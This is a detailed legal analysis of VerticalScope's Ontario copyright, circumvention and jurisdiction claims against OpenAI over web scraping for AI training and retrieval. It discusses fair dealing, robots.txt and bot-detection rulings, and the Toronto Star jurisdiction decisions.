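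The market effect could also be less favourable to OpenAI. The previews were short and often of low quality, and they encouraged people to buy the songs. A good answer about the truck may leave the user with no reason to visit AutoGuide.com, where VerticalScope would show them ads. In *CCH*, the Supreme Court quoted the English judge Lord Denning, who thought it may be unfair to use extracts "to convey the same information as the author, for a rival purpose". VerticalScope's complaint is similar. OpenAI could point to users who click through to the review from ChatGPT, and figures on how many do so would be useful evidence for either side.

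Copying for retrieval more clearly serves a purpose listed in the Copyright Act than copying for training does, but it is more likely to replace a visit to the original page. A judge could therefore find training fair and some retrieval unfair, or the reverse.

### Would American fair use rulings help?

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that AI companies had made fair use of books in training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup, who also decided the *Bright Data* case, held that training the Claude models was highly transformative, meaning that Anthropic had used the books for a very different purpose, to build software that writes new text. The authors had not alleged that Claude's answers copied their books. Alsup also ruled, however, that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies, and Anthropic later settled.

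An Ontario judge would not have to give the word "transformative" the same importance as American courts do. When SOCAN relied on a New York decision that ringtone previews were not transformative, the Supreme Court of Canada warned against automatically importing American copyright concepts and found the song previews fair. Fair dealing allows fewer purposes than fair use, but once a defendant's purpose qualifies, a Canadian court can be more generous than an American one.

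The reasoning behind "transformative" could still help OpenAI, because a training copy is less likely to compete with the truck review if training uses the review for something other than telling people about the truck. Judge Alsup's objection to Anthropic's permanent library would also be relevant in Canada, because the character factor covers what happens to copies after use. That comparison would be of limited use to VerticalScope, since Anthropic took its books from pirate sites and VerticalScope published its articles openly on the web.

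Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta*, mainly because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. He thought that training on books without permission would often be illegal because a model could flood the market with competing books, a theory American lawyers call market dilution. He rejected as circular the argument that lost fees for AI training licences counted as harm. That part of his reasoning fits well with the discussion of licences in *CCH*.

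The market dilution argument is less certain to succeed in Canada. Under *CCH*, courts consider whether "the reproduced work" is likely to compete with the original, and that wording suggests a copy rather than a new article on the same subject. But the six factors are not a complete list, so VerticalScope could still ask the court to consider dilution. The argument might work better for generic buying guides than for road tests, since ChatGPT can't test-drive a vehicle.

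In September 2026, the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled against the AI developer ROSS in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*. ROSS had used case summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database, to train a competing legal search tool. The Rio Times (2026) noted in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that the court distinguished the tool from generative AI. The emphasis on direct competition would make sense to a Canadian judge. VerticalScope could use this reasoning against retrieval, where ChatGPT and AutoGuide.com may answer the same question for the same person. It is less useful against training, because a general language model is not the same kind of product as a car review site.

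The US government has also taken OpenAI's side in the *New York Times* case, according to AFP's *U.S. government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the government's filing was one of 20 supporting briefs OpenAI cited to the court, and that several of them dispute the market dilution theory. In early November, the publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were waiting to learn whether the judge would decide fair use without a trial. They had asked the judge not to rule for OpenAI and Microsoft, warning that the companies wanted to copy entire articles freely, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

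The American government's support does not bind even the New York judge and has no legal authority in Ontario. A Canadian court might learn from a detailed ruling on how OpenAI's training works, but a political preference for letting American AI companies train freely would not help it interpret Canada's Copyright Act.

### The exception for temporary copies

OpenAI could also rely on section 30.71 of the Copyright Act, which allows copies that are essential to a technological process and last no longer than that process. The copying does not have to be fair, but its only purpose must be to enable a use that does not infringe copyright.

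During training, a computer loads a small batch of text into memory, adjusts the model's weights and moves on to the next batch. The copy in memory is essential to training and may exist for less than a second. OpenAI could argue that this copy also helps with a lawful use, because copyright does not give owners control over finding statistical patterns in text.

The saved dataset is a much bigger problem for OpenAI. The company might describe years of training successive models as one long technological process, but a judge would probably reject that argument, because almost any copy would then count as temporary as long as a company still planned to use it. The exception might therefore protect the copies in a computer's memory but not the stored copies they came from, which would help OpenAI only a little.

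Retrieval fits the exception better if OpenAI discards the page as soon as ChatGPT has answered. The answer must also be lawful. If it reproduces a substantial part of the truck review without permission and the court finds that unfair, the exception does not apply, because the temporary copy helped with an infringing use.

### Canada's debate over text and data mining

AI training depends on text and data mining, which means copying large collections of material and analyzing them by computer to find patterns. Canada's Copyright Act has no exception for this. Michael Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, points out that Singapore has an exception that covers commercial uses, and that the Israeli government considers AI training generally lawful under its fair use rules.

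Committees of Canada's House of Commons have recommended opposite approaches. In 2019 the industry committee favoured allowing this kind of analysis. The submission *Addressing Opportunities, Risks, and Regulation of AI in Canada's Strategic Industries* supports that position, arguing that consent requirements would shut out academics, non-profits and small companies and leave AI development to the largest firms. In April 2026 the heritage committee called instead for an opt-in rule, under which developers could not train on a work without the owner's prior permission. It also wanted developers to disclose the sources of their training data.

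Geist warns that the opt-in rule could lead AI companies to leave out Canadian material, just as Meta blocked news in Canada after Parliament passed a law that would have made it pay for news links. That could happen, but a website that wants to be paid or left alone may not mind. Access Copyright and Copibec (2026), which collect licence fees for writers and publishers, asked the government in May not to introduce any exception for text and data mining.

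The federal government has not chosen between these positions. It held a consultation in 2024, and CFJC Today's *News, cultural groups want clarity on copyright after Ottawa releases AI strategy* (2026) reports that creators and publishers wanted the government to act against unlicensed training. Google said existing law exempted training but still asked for an explicit exemption, and Cohere wanted the law to make clear that training does not infringe.

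Proposals to change the Copyright Act should carry little weight in deciding what it means now, since people often want Parliament to confirm what they believe the law already says. VerticalScope might argue that AI companies would not ask for an exemption if they were confident in the current law. OpenAI could reply that the heritage committee would not need to propose a consent rule if the Act clearly contained one.

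The government's AI strategy of June 2026 did not settle the matter. The word "copyright" does not appear in its 50 pages, although the AI minister had promised the previous summer to address it, according to Global News' *Canada's AI strategy doesn't mention copyright. Ottawa says 'stay tuned'* (2026). The digital bills the government introduced that month dealt with privacy and children's use of social media, according to Karadeglija's *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (2026).

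In March, Culture Minister Marc Miller said there was no "particular need" to open up copyright law, which he said already protected creators. CFJC Today reports that Miller did not answer when asked whether Canada would support or oppose a text and data mining exception in trade talks with the United States. In late June, a spokesperson had no update on the government's plans. Even if Parliament passed such an exception, it probably would not excuse OpenAI's earlier copying, because Canadian courts presume that new laws apply only to the future unless Parliament clearly provides otherwise.

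## Whether OpenAI circumvented technical protections

VerticalScope says its websites had technology to keep scrapers out, and that OpenAI or crawlers working for it got past that technology. Circumvention is a separate wrong under the Copyright Act, so VerticalScope might win on this claim even if a court found that AI training was fair dealing. The claim also covers the forum posts, which the infringement claim leaves out.

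To prove circumvention, VerticalScope has to identify a barrier that the Act protects and show that OpenAI went around it. Proof that OpenAI copied a page is not enough, because if RedFlagDeals sends the tire thread to anyone who requests it, a crawler can copy the thread without bypassing a barrier.

### What the Act prohibits

Section 41 of the Copyright Act defines a technological protection measure as an "effective technology, device or component" that, in its ordinary operation, either controls access to a work and is used with the copyright owner's authorisation, or restricts copying and other acts that copyright reserves to the owner. A password on a members-only repair guide controls access, while software that lets members read the guide but stops them from saving it restricts copying.

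Circumventing an access control means descrambling or decrypting a work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the control, without the copyright owner's authority.

Section 41.1 prohibits people from circumventing access controls but not copying restrictions, although a copy made by circumventing a restriction may infringe copyright. The Act also prohibits selling tools and services made for circumventing either kind of measure. VerticalScope wants a declaration about measures that "prescribed access to, and restricted copying of" its works. The part about copying adds little, because VerticalScope does not accuse OpenAI of selling circumvention tools.

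The Act does not define "effective". The word can't mean unbeatable, or a measure would lose its legal protection as soon as someone got past it. But a measure must presumably do more than state the owner's wishes.

### The five measures

VerticalScope lists five kinds of protection in paragraph 36 of its claim:

| Measure | What it does | Does it block or ask? | Is it an access control? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
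| Network-level protections | A content delivery network passes pages to visitors through its own servers, and a firewall refuses requests that match certain rules | The firewall blocks. The network alone does neither | Probably, if a firewall rule refuses crawlers |
| Rate limits | Count a visitor's requests over short periods, such as ten or sixty seconds, and slow down or refuse the excess | Slow or block | Unclear |
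| Bot detection | Tries to tell programs from people, so that the site can refuse the programs | Monitoring does neither. Controls can block | Probably, if it refuses crawlers |
| robots.txt | Lists pages that crawlers should not visit | Asks | Probably not |
| Login | Shows certain pages only to people with an account | Blocks | Yes, for the pages behind it |

The login system fits the definition best, but it may be the least important of the protections. It does not control access to the tire thread, which anyone can read without an account. VerticalScope does not say which pages require an account or allege that OpenAI ever used one.

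Rate limits are harder to classify because they control how fast a visitor can collect pages but leave every page available. OpenAI could argue that they exist to protect servers from overload. VerticalScope could respond that limiting speed also limits access for someone who wants two billion posts. Even if a court agreed with VerticalScope, a crawler that stayed within the limit would not have circumvented it.

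Firewalls and bot detection are more promising, but VerticalScope would have to show what its systems did. Some firewall rules are meant to stop hacking and might have no effect on a crawler that only reads pages. VerticalScope says it applies its protections "broadly" across its sites, with extra rules on some of them, but it does not say which sites had the extra rules or when it introduced each measure. The dates matter because a bot detection system installed in 2024, for example, could not have controlled access to anything OpenAI copied in 2019.

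VerticalScope's account of what OpenAI did also lacks detail. It says OpenAI "purposely ignored and/or evaded" its restrictions, which combines two different acts, since a crawler can simply ignore robots.txt but has to evade a firewall. Elsewhere, VerticalScope says OpenAI knew or should have known that scraping so widely was likely to circumvent measures like these. It infers this from the scale of the scraping and does not identify any occasion when a crawler got into a VerticalScope system that had refused it. The opinion piece that CIPPIC published on the news publishers' lawsuit criticised the publishers' claim for the same gap.

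### Is robots.txt more than a request?

The news publishers also rely on robots.txt in their circumvention claim, according to Business Law Today, so an Ontario court may rule on that argument in their case before it does in VerticalScope's. A federal judge in New York has already decided the question in OpenAI's favour.

Ziff Davis, the owner of CNET, Mashable and IGN, sued OpenAI under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American law against circumvention. Like VerticalScope, it earns money mainly from ads and generally doesn't use a paywall. Ziff Davis said it had used robots.txt files to tell GPTBot not to crawl its sites, and that OpenAI had ignored them. Judge Stein dismissed this claim on 15 December 2025 in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2025). He compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn.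 He added that ignoring the file would not be circumvention even if it did control access, because OpenAI had not disabled or broken into anything.

Ziff Davis tried to amend its complaint to allege that reputable companies set their crawlers to obey robots.txt by default. The company also wanted to allege that OpenAI had done so until its employees found that this hindered their work, and had then reconfigured GPTBot to bypass the file. Three days after the first ruling, Stein (2025) refused to allow the amendment. He reasoned that even if the allegations were true, robots.txt keeps a crawler out only if the crawler's maker chooses to obey it.

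*Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) suggests that a Canadian court might refer to the American cases because the two countries' rules are similar. Under the DMCA, a measure effectively controls access only if a visitor needs to apply information, a process or a treatment to get in. VerticalScope could point out that Canada's Act has no such test, which would give an Ontario judge more freedom to decide what "effective" means. But the measure must still control access, and a file that a crawler can ignore probably does not.

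An older American case gives VerticalScope a little more support. In 2007, a federal court in Pennsylvania treated a robots.txt file as a protective measure because the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, blocked access to pages that the file disallowed. Judge Stein distinguished that case because the file there stopped people from seeing the pages, and the Pennsylvania court had itself warned against applying its conclusion to every robots.txt file. VerticalScope could make a similar argument if its firewall automatically blocked crawlers listed in robots.txt, although the firewall would then be the real barrier.

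### Pages open to people but closed to crawlers

OpenAI can also argue more broadly that VerticalScope cannot claim to control access to forums it wants the public to read.

VerticalScope's best answer comes from Reddit's lawsuit against SerpApi, which sells a tool for scraping Google's search results, and Perplexity, an AI search company. Reddit alleges that Perplexity used the tool to collect excerpts of Reddit posts from those results, bypassing SearchGuard, a Google system meant to block automated visitors. SerpApi and Perplexity argued that SearchGuard could not control access to pages that people could view freely. A federal court in New York rejected this argument on 31 July 2026. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge compared SearchGuard to a facial recognition system that opens a front door for residents but not for other visitors.

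This reasoning would suit VerticalScope's bot detection, because a forum can admit car owners while blocking crawlers. The Canadian definition refers to controlling access to a work and does not require the owner to keep everyone out.

In the Reddit ruling, however, the judge had to assume that Reddit's allegations were true. Reddit also described a particular system and how the defendants got past it, while VerticalScope has so far described only categories of protection. The court dismissed a claim based on the DMCA's separate rule about copying restrictions, because SearchGuard did not control what people did with the content once they had it. VerticalScope would probably face the same problem if it argued that a forum's bot detection restricts copying.

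Google did worse with its own lawsuit over the same system. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California dismissed Google's claims against SerpApi on 20 July 2026. She held that SearchGuard did not control access to a copyrighted work when a results page had no copyrighted content. For pages that did, such as those with a licensed image, Google had not shown that the copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard. She gave Google 21 days to try again on the second point only.

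The absence of copyrighted content should be a smaller problem for VerticalScope. A post that only gives a tire price may have no copyright, but a long thread will usually contain at least a few replies that do. In the Reddit case, the judge thought even some short excerpts in search results could be original enough for copyright.

Canada's leading case on circumvention, *Nintendo v. King*, also offers VerticalScope some support. In 2017, the Federal Court awarded Nintendo $12.76 million against a retailer that sold devices for playing unauthorised games on Nintendo consoles. According to Smart & Biggar's *Nintendo awarded $12.7 million for circumvention of technological protection measures* (2017), this was the first time the court had considered circumvention on the merits. The retailer could not use console owners' existing access to the operating system and authorised games as a defence,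 according to a digest in Law Times. VerticalScope could argue by analogy that the public's access to a forum does not excuse a crawler that the forum tries to keep out.

The analogy is loose, since Nintendo did not offer its games to the public for free. The court's reading of "circumvent" could be more useful. According to MBM's *Nintendo of America Inc. v King, 2017 FC 246*, the court treated the list of acts in the definition as open-ended and held that imitating a protection measure could qualify. VerticalScope alleges that OpenAI used undeclared crawlers. If VerticalScope's systems would have refused a crawler they identified as OpenAI's, a Canadian judge could well find that OpenAI avoided those systems by concealing its crawlers' identity.

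Evidence that one of OpenAI's declared crawlers copied a page may do little to show circumvention. If VerticalScope's logs show that GPTBot received the tire thread at one of the IP addresses OpenAI publishes, they would prove the visit but also suggest that VerticalScope's bot controls had let in a crawler that identified itself accurately. A visit from an undeclared crawler would fit the circumvention claim much better, but VerticalScope would then have to prove that the crawler was operated for OpenAI.

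If the crawler belonged to a contractor, OpenAI could add that the contractor did the circumventing. VerticalScope says OpenAI "authorized, and/or induced" the circumvention, but section 41.1 mentions neither. The Reddit ruling may help VerticalScope here too. The judge allowed the claim that Perplexity itself had circumvented SearchGuard, even though it used another company's tool, because Perplexity allegedly set the parameters and ran the searches. A company that only bought a finished dataset from a contractor would be in a better position than Perplexity.

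### Does fair dealing excuse circumvention?

Under the Copyright Act, fair dealing does not infringe copyright, but it is not among the Act's specific exceptions to the circumvention rule, which include one for making computer programs work together. On a literal reading, OpenAI could be liable for getting past a firewall to copy material, even if fair dealing entitled it to make the copy.

*Nintendo v. King* did not settle whether the rule covers a lock that only controls access when no copyright infringement follows. Slaw, a Canadian legal magazine, criticised the court for glossing over this question. The retailer had presented no evidence, so the judge had little chance to explore such questions. American courts disagree about a similar issue, and the judge in Reddit's case declined to take a side.

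The Federal Court came closer to an answer in its second major decision about Blacklock's Reporter, the paywalled Ottawa news service. Parks Canada, a federal agency, had bought a single subscription in 2013 and shared the password and articles internally. Blacklock's sued but dropped the case in July 2020, one day after the government served a counterclaim. The government went ahead anyway and asked the court to declare that Parks Canada had done nothing wrong.

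In 2024, Justice Roy largely agreed with the government, declaring that Parks Canada's use of the password was fair dealing and that lawfully obtaining and using a password was not circumvention. Smart & Biggar's *Fair dealing may override prohibitions on technological protection measure circumvention* summarises the decision as holding that neither passwords nor paywalls are automatically technological protection measures. Geist (2024) considered the analysis of digital locks the most notable part of the ruling. Sookman (2024) called the decision "riddled with mistakes" in *Understanding subscription licenses, fair dealing and legal protection for TPMs in Canada*.

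The Federal Court of Appeal set both declarations aside on 19 March 2026. In *1395804 Ontario Ltd. v. Attorney General of Canada*, Webb (2026) wrote for all three judges that the declarations had no practical use because Blacklock's had dropped its lawsuit. He also held that Justice Roy's comment that the paywall was not the protection measure was unnecessary to the decision, and he neither endorsed nor criticised the comment.

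Lawyers on different sides have read the appeal decision to suit their positions. Lenczner Slaght (2026), which represents VerticalScope, called it "a victory for rightsholders" that removed Justice Roy's guidance from the law. CIPPIC, which had intervened in the appeal, said in *Blacklock's Appeal Decided on Mootness* (2026) that the decision left his analysis of digital locks standing. MBM, which acted for Blacklock's, described the analysis as non-binding in *Blacklock's Reporter v. Attorney General of Canada, 2026 FCA 56* and said its client planned to pursue the issue in another case.

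MBM's description seems the most accurate. Justice Roy's reasoning is not binding, but the appeal court did not reject it, and OpenAI can still ask an Ontario judge to adopt it. It might not help OpenAI much, because Parks Canada had paid for its password and Justice Roy stressed that there had been no hacking, whereas VerticalScope alleges that OpenAI deliberately evaded systems meant to keep it out.

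Justice Roy also complained that neither side in the case had provided expert evidence about what the protection measure was or how it worked, and noted that courts in Ontario and Alberta had refused to decide circumvention questions without a solid factual basis. VerticalScope will therefore probably need an engineer to explain each of its five measures, including how they worked years ago.

### Who can sue over forum posts?

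Section 41.1 entitles "the owner of the copyright in a work" to sue someone who circumvents an access control. Since forum members probably own the copyright in their posts, the circumvention claim may fail for most of the material it covers. VerticalScope could try section 41.23 instead, but it would face the same obstacles as in a claim for infringement of the posts.

The American rulings don't solve this problem. The DMCA allows "any person injured" by circumvention to sue, and the courts in both SerpApi cases held that this was not limited to copyright owners. Canada's Parliament chose narrower wording, so an Ontario judge could agree with the Reddit ruling's entire analysis of bot detection and still find that VerticalScope is the wrong plaintiff for the posts.

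The posts present a second difficulty, because an access control is protected only if the copyright owner authorised its use. The forum members must therefore have authorised VerticalScope's bot detection. Google's claim over licensed images failed on a similar point. Reddit did better because its user agreement and its contract with Google supported the view that users had broadly authorised such protections. Internet Cases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* suggests that businesses should put such authority in writing. VerticalScope may have done so, but its claim omits the clause in which users license their posts.

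VerticalScope's best reply is that the same firewall may protect both staff reviews and users' comments on AutoGuide.com. If OpenAI circumvented it to reach a review, VerticalScope could sue as the owner of the review, and an order to stop circumventing the firewall would protect the comments too. This argument would be less useful on a forum with few or no professional articles, and it would not let VerticalScope collect damages for billions of posts.

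### Copies from Common Crawl

OpenAI's use of Common Crawl weakens the circumvention claim at least as much as it weakens the contract claim. If OpenAI downloaded the tire thread from that public archive, it never encountered VerticalScope's firewall, rate limits or bot detection. It would not have had to circumvent any protection at Common Crawl either, because anyone can download the archive for free.

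VerticalScope could argue that Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, circumvented the measures when it first collected the thread. But the Act gives a remedy against the person who circumvented them, and VerticalScope does not allege that OpenAI directed Common Crawl. VerticalScope would also have to show that its systems were set up to block CCBot, because there was no circumvention if they let it in.

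VerticalScope could argue more boldly that OpenAI "avoided" its protections, as the statutory definition puts it, by getting the same posts from somewhere else. The ordinary meaning of the word might stretch that far, but it would lead to the strange result that someone who read an old forum post in a public archive could be circumventing a firewall they had never encountered, on a website they had never visited. A judge would probably want some act directed at the measure itself.

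VerticalScope can still sue over pages that OpenAI or its contractors collected directly, including pages that ChatGPT retrieves today. But it will have to separate those pages from the ones in Common Crawl, which its claim does not do. Showing that OpenAI copied an AutoGuide.com review from any source may be enough for infringement, but for circumvention VerticalScope must also prove where OpenAI got the review and what technical protections were in place at the time.

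## Whether Canadian courts and copyright law reach copying done abroad

Suppose OpenAI's crawler, running on a server in Iowa, saved the AutoGuide.com truck review to a training dataset in the same building. To win its infringement claim, VerticalScope would have to show that an Ontario court has personal jurisdiction (legal power) over OpenAI, an American company. It would also have to show that the territorial scope of Canada's Copyright Act extends to a copy made in Iowa.

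OpenAI could lose on jurisdiction and still win on the reach of the Copyright Act, or the reverse. If the court had no jurisdiction over OpenAI, the whole Ontario case would end, including the contract claim. If the court had jurisdiction but the Act did not cover copying abroad, VerticalScope would lose only its copyright claims over foreign copies. In November 2026, OpenAI lost on personal jurisdiction in the news publishers' case, and eleven days later Meta won a case about training in the United States.

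### The Toronto Star case

The publishers sued on 28 November 2024 (Osman, *The OpenAI Copyright Lawsuit*, 2025). Before defending the case on its merits, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss it.

OpenAI argued that the court lacked jurisdiction over the subject matter because the alleged infringement happened outside Canada, according to JD Supra's *No Office, No Problem*. It also denied that the court had jurisdiction over the OpenAI companies, saying they were not located in Ontario, did no business there, and did their training and crawling elsewhere, according to Medicine Hat News' *News publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario* (2025). If those arguments failed, OpenAI wanted the judge to leave the dispute to an American court.

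In August 2025, the court sealed parts of the affidavits OpenAI had filed for this motion, according to the law firm Deeth Williams Wall. VerticalScope and the publishers have the same lawyers, but those lawyers can't simply reuse the sealed evidence in VerticalScope's lawsuit.

*Ontario Court Confirms Authority Over Challenges to AI Content Use*, by Wolanski and Taillieu, dates Justice Kimmel's ruling to 7 November 2025. She first considered whether the court had jurisdiction over the subject matter. The Superior Court can hear almost any kind of dispute unless a statute or an agreement, such as an arbitration agreement, takes that power away. She held that the reach of the Copyright Act was irrelevant to this power.

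The judge therefore did not decide whether copying in Iowa can infringe Canadian copyright. Barry Sookman (2025) points out that OpenAI had not used a procedural rule that would have raised that issue directly, and that the judge left OpenAI free to do so later.

### How Ontario got jurisdiction over an American company

To decide personal jurisdiction, Justice Kimmel used the test from *Club Resorts v. Van Breda*, a 2012 Supreme Court of Canada decision about Canadians harmed at resorts in Cuba. The plaintiff must first show a recognised connection between the dispute and the province. The defendant can then try to show that the connection is too weak to justify a trial there.

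The court in *Van Breda* listed four connections for lawsuits over torts (civil wrongs such as negligence or defamation), and one is enough. Justice Kimmel found three of them in the publishers' case, and VerticalScope pleads the same three:

| Connection with Ontario | Justice Kimmel's ruling | VerticalScope's allegations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The defendant lives or has its home there | She did not rely on this | None. All six companies have head offices in California |
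| The defendant carries on business there | Some OpenAI companies did, through online activity | Similar online activity, plus employees in Canada and servers in Toronto |
| The defendant committed a tort there | The publishers had a good arguable case against some companies | Copying from sites run in Toronto, and answers sent to Canadians |
| Someone made a connected contract there | The publishers' website terms qualified | OpenAI accepted the Terms of Use, and VerticalScope received that acceptance in Toronto |

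The finding that OpenAI carried on business in Ontario is the most open to criticism. Justice Kimmel relied on British Columbia rulings in *Equustek*. In that case, Google had no servers, staff or premises in the province, but it gathered information there with its crawler and sold services to local customers. She pointed to OpenAI's crawling of at least some Canadian websites, its services for Ontario users, and its advertising, trademarks and contracts.

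Barry Sookman objects that she did not mention two later Supreme Court decisions, *Chevron* and *H.M.B. Holdings*, which he reads as requiring a physical presence. *Van Breda* itself supports his objection, because the court said that carrying on business requires an "actual, not only virtual, presence", such as an office. But the court said it was not deciding whether online trade could ever be enough. OpenAI signs up and charges customers in Ontario, which is far more than running a website that people there can open.

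VerticalScope seems to have drafted its claim with this dispute in mind. The claim's description of OpenAI OpCo closely follows Justice Kimmel's findings, including the crawling of "at least some websites" in Canada. But VerticalScope also alleges a physical presence, saying that OpenAI serves Canadians partly through "Canada-based employees". It doesn't specify how many there are, where they work, or which OpenAI company employs them.

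Justice Kimmel based the tort connection on the scraping of websites hosted in Ontario or elsewhere in Canada, the transfer of that data abroad, and its use in products for Canadians. This required only a good arguable case, so she did not find that OpenAI had infringed copyright in Ontario. The contract connection had the same low threshold and depended on the website terms.

OpenAI then failed to show that these connections were too weak. Other foreign companies succeeded in *Sinclair v. Venezia Turismo*, where a Canadian traveller sued them over an injury abroad and the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that Ontario courts had no jurisdiction (*Judgment on appeal*, 2025). The traveller had relied on an Ontario credit card agreement, but those companies were not parties to it. In the publishers' case, the alleged contracts were with OpenAI and concerned the copying in dispute.

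OpenAI's remaining argument was *forum non conveniens*, under which a court that has jurisdiction can decline to hear a case if the defendant proves that a court elsewhere is clearly more suitable. Judges consider practical matters such as the location of witnesses and evidence, the applicable law, and the risk of conflicting rulings. Justice Kimmel held that OpenAI had not proved that another court was clearly more suitable.

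### The six companies that stayed in the case

The Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *Endorsement* (2025) on the sealing request names ten OpenAI defendants. Lenczner Slaght's *Canadian News Media Companies v OpenAI (Jurisdiction Motion)* lists the six that Justice Kimmel kept in the case: OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI OpCo, OpenAI, LLC, OpenAI Holdings, OAI Corporation and OpenAI Global. She released the other four, OpenAI GP and three companies connected with OpenAI's start-up investment fund.

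VerticalScope sued exactly the six defendants that remained. Of these, OpenAI, Inc. is now called OpenAI Foundation, and OpenAI, LLC is now called OAI International, Inc. VerticalScope avoided an argument that its lawyers had already lost by leaving out the other four.

VerticalScope may still have some trouble establishing jurisdiction over the Foundation. It says the Foundation carried on business in Ontario between 2015 and 2019 "in the same manner as OpCo now does". That can't be quite right, because ChatGPT did not exist then and OpenAI had no mass-market product to sell there. The Foundation might have crawled Canadian websites in those years, but that alone is a weaker connection than the one Justice Kimmel described for OpenAI as a whole.

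VerticalScope accuses the three holding companies only of profiting from the other defendants' conduct. OpenAI could argue that the court lacks jurisdiction over them, since a parent company does not normally carry on business somewhere just because its subsidiary does. But the same three companies remained defendants in the publishers' case, so an Ontario judge would need a reason to treat them differently here.

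### The Court of Appeal's decision

The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal (2026 ONCA 814) on 13 November 2026, as BNN Bloomberg reported, so the publishers can continue their lawsuit against the six companies in Ontario. Any legal rule on which the Court of Appeal based its decision also binds the judge in VerticalScope's case.

The appeal was about jurisdiction, so its dismissal does not decide where training infringes copyright. It also does not establish that all three of Justice Kimmel's connections are sound, because one would have been enough to keep the case in Ontario.

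OpenAI could ask the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal. The usual sixty-day time limit would run out on 12 January 2027. The Court accepts only a small share of such requests, but the question of when an online business is present in a province matters to many other companies.

Another appeal to that court, over an alleged price-fixing conspiracy, raised the question of where a tort takes place when people act in one country and cause harm in another. Meta and CIPPIC, the University of Ottawa clinic, both intervened. In its *Factum of the Intervener, Samuelson-Glushko Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic*, CIPPIC argued against a rule that looks only at where the wrongdoer acted, noting that online activity may pass through servers in several countries and that wrongdoers can hide their location. For torts that consist of conveying content to people, such as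 defamation, it said the wrong occurs where the audience receives the content.

CIPPIC includes misappropriation of intellectual property among the wrongs its argument covers. Its reasoning would help VerticalScope with ChatGPT's answers, which people in Canada read, but much less with training, because a dataset on a private server has no audience. A rule based only on the wrongdoer's location would weaken VerticalScope's tort-based connection to Ontario, but VerticalScope could still rely on the alleged contract and OpenAI's business there.

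### Can VerticalScope keep its case in Ontario?

If OpenAI wants to challenge jurisdiction again, it must do so before it files a defence or a notice that it intends to defend. Otherwise the court will normally treat it as having accepted the court's authority. After the Court of Appeal's ruling, a second challenge looks unlikely to succeed unless OpenAI can show that VerticalScope's case differs from the earlier case in an important way.

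One difference that helps VerticalScope is that visitors accept the authority of the Ontario courts in its Terms of Use. If OpenAI is bound by the terms, VerticalScope hardly needs *Van Breda*, because agreement is a separate basis for jurisdiction. OpenAI would also need a strong reason to avoid being held to a promise to litigate in Ontario. Canadian courts sometimes refuse to enforce such clauses against consumers, but OpenAI is a large business.

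The weakness is that the clause binds OpenAI only if a crawler's visits made a contract. At this stage, VerticalScope probably has to show only a good arguable case that they did, and Justice Kimmel has already accepted that there was such a case for the publishers' terms. At trial, VerticalScope would have to prove the contract. If the court then found no contract, the other claims would not necessarily end, since VerticalScope also relies on OpenAI's business in Ontario.

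The claim cites several parts of Ontario's rules on serving defendants outside the province, including those for contracts, torts and companies that carry on business in Ontario. These rules let VerticalScope serve the claim without a judge's permission, but they do not prove that the court has jurisdiction.

OpenAI could again argue that a court in the United States would be more suitable. Its engineers and records are mostly there, and American judges are already hearing many lawsuits over its training data. But VerticalScope is a Toronto company suing mainly under Canadian statutes and a contract governed by Ontario law. There is little reason to have an American judge learn that law from experts if an Ontario judge already knows it. Engineers can testify by video, and both sides will exchange most of their documents electronically.

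Winning on jurisdiction would not help VerticalScope prove infringement. JD Supra concludes from the Toronto Star case that Canadian courts may take jurisdiction over a company whose services affect Canadian intellectual property or users. That is a reasonable warning to American companies, but an effect in Canada is not one of the four *Van Breda* connections, and it is not enough to make a foreign copy an infringement.

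### Two tests for copyright across borders

Parliament's laws normally apply only within Canada, and the Copyright Act does not give owners a general right to control copying in other countries. But it is often unclear where an act on the internet takes place. Canadian courts have developed different tests for communicating a work and for reproducing it.

The test for communication comes from *SOCAN v. Canadian Association of Internet Providers*, a 2004 Supreme Court case in which SOCAN, the music royalty collector, wanted internet providers to pay for music that people downloaded. The Court asked whether the communication had a "real and substantial connection" to Canada. It rejected the rule used by the Copyright Board, which sets royalties, that a communication took place in Canada only if it came from a server there. A judge should consider the location of the content provider, the server,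 the intermediaries and the person who receives the work. Canadian law can therefore apply whether the work is sent from Canada or received there.

The federal courts apply a stricter test to reproduction. *Sirius Canada v. CMRRA/SODRAC* (2010) concerned satellite radio services whose music was copied onto servers in the United States. The Federal Court of Appeal held that those copies did not infringe under Canadian law, and that a company did not infringe by authorising them from Canada. The Federal Court took the same approach in *Maier Estate v. Bulger* (2024), a dispute over the work of the photographer Vivian Maier. Barry Sookman reads these decisions to mean that the test depends only on where the new copy is fixed in material form, regardless of where the original is.

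It makes sense to treat the communication and reproduction rights differently because a communication's sender and receiver may be in different countries, while a copy on a hard drive is in one place. A test based only on the server's location would therefore ignore where a communication is received. For copies, a rule based on location is also easier to follow, since a developer in Iowa would otherwise have to comply with the copyright law of every country whose websites it copied.

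Under the strict rule, though, a company in Toronto can copy a Canadian website and escape Canadian copyright law by saving the pages in Iowa. VerticalScope could argue that the copying begins when a crawler takes a page from a Canadian site, and that the real and substantial connection test should therefore cover it. Justice Kimmel's ruling gives this argument some support, because she used the 2004 decision when she found an arguable tort in Ontario. But Barry Sookman criticises her for not mentioning *Sirius* or *Maier Estate*, and she was deciding only whether the lawsuit could begin in Ontario.

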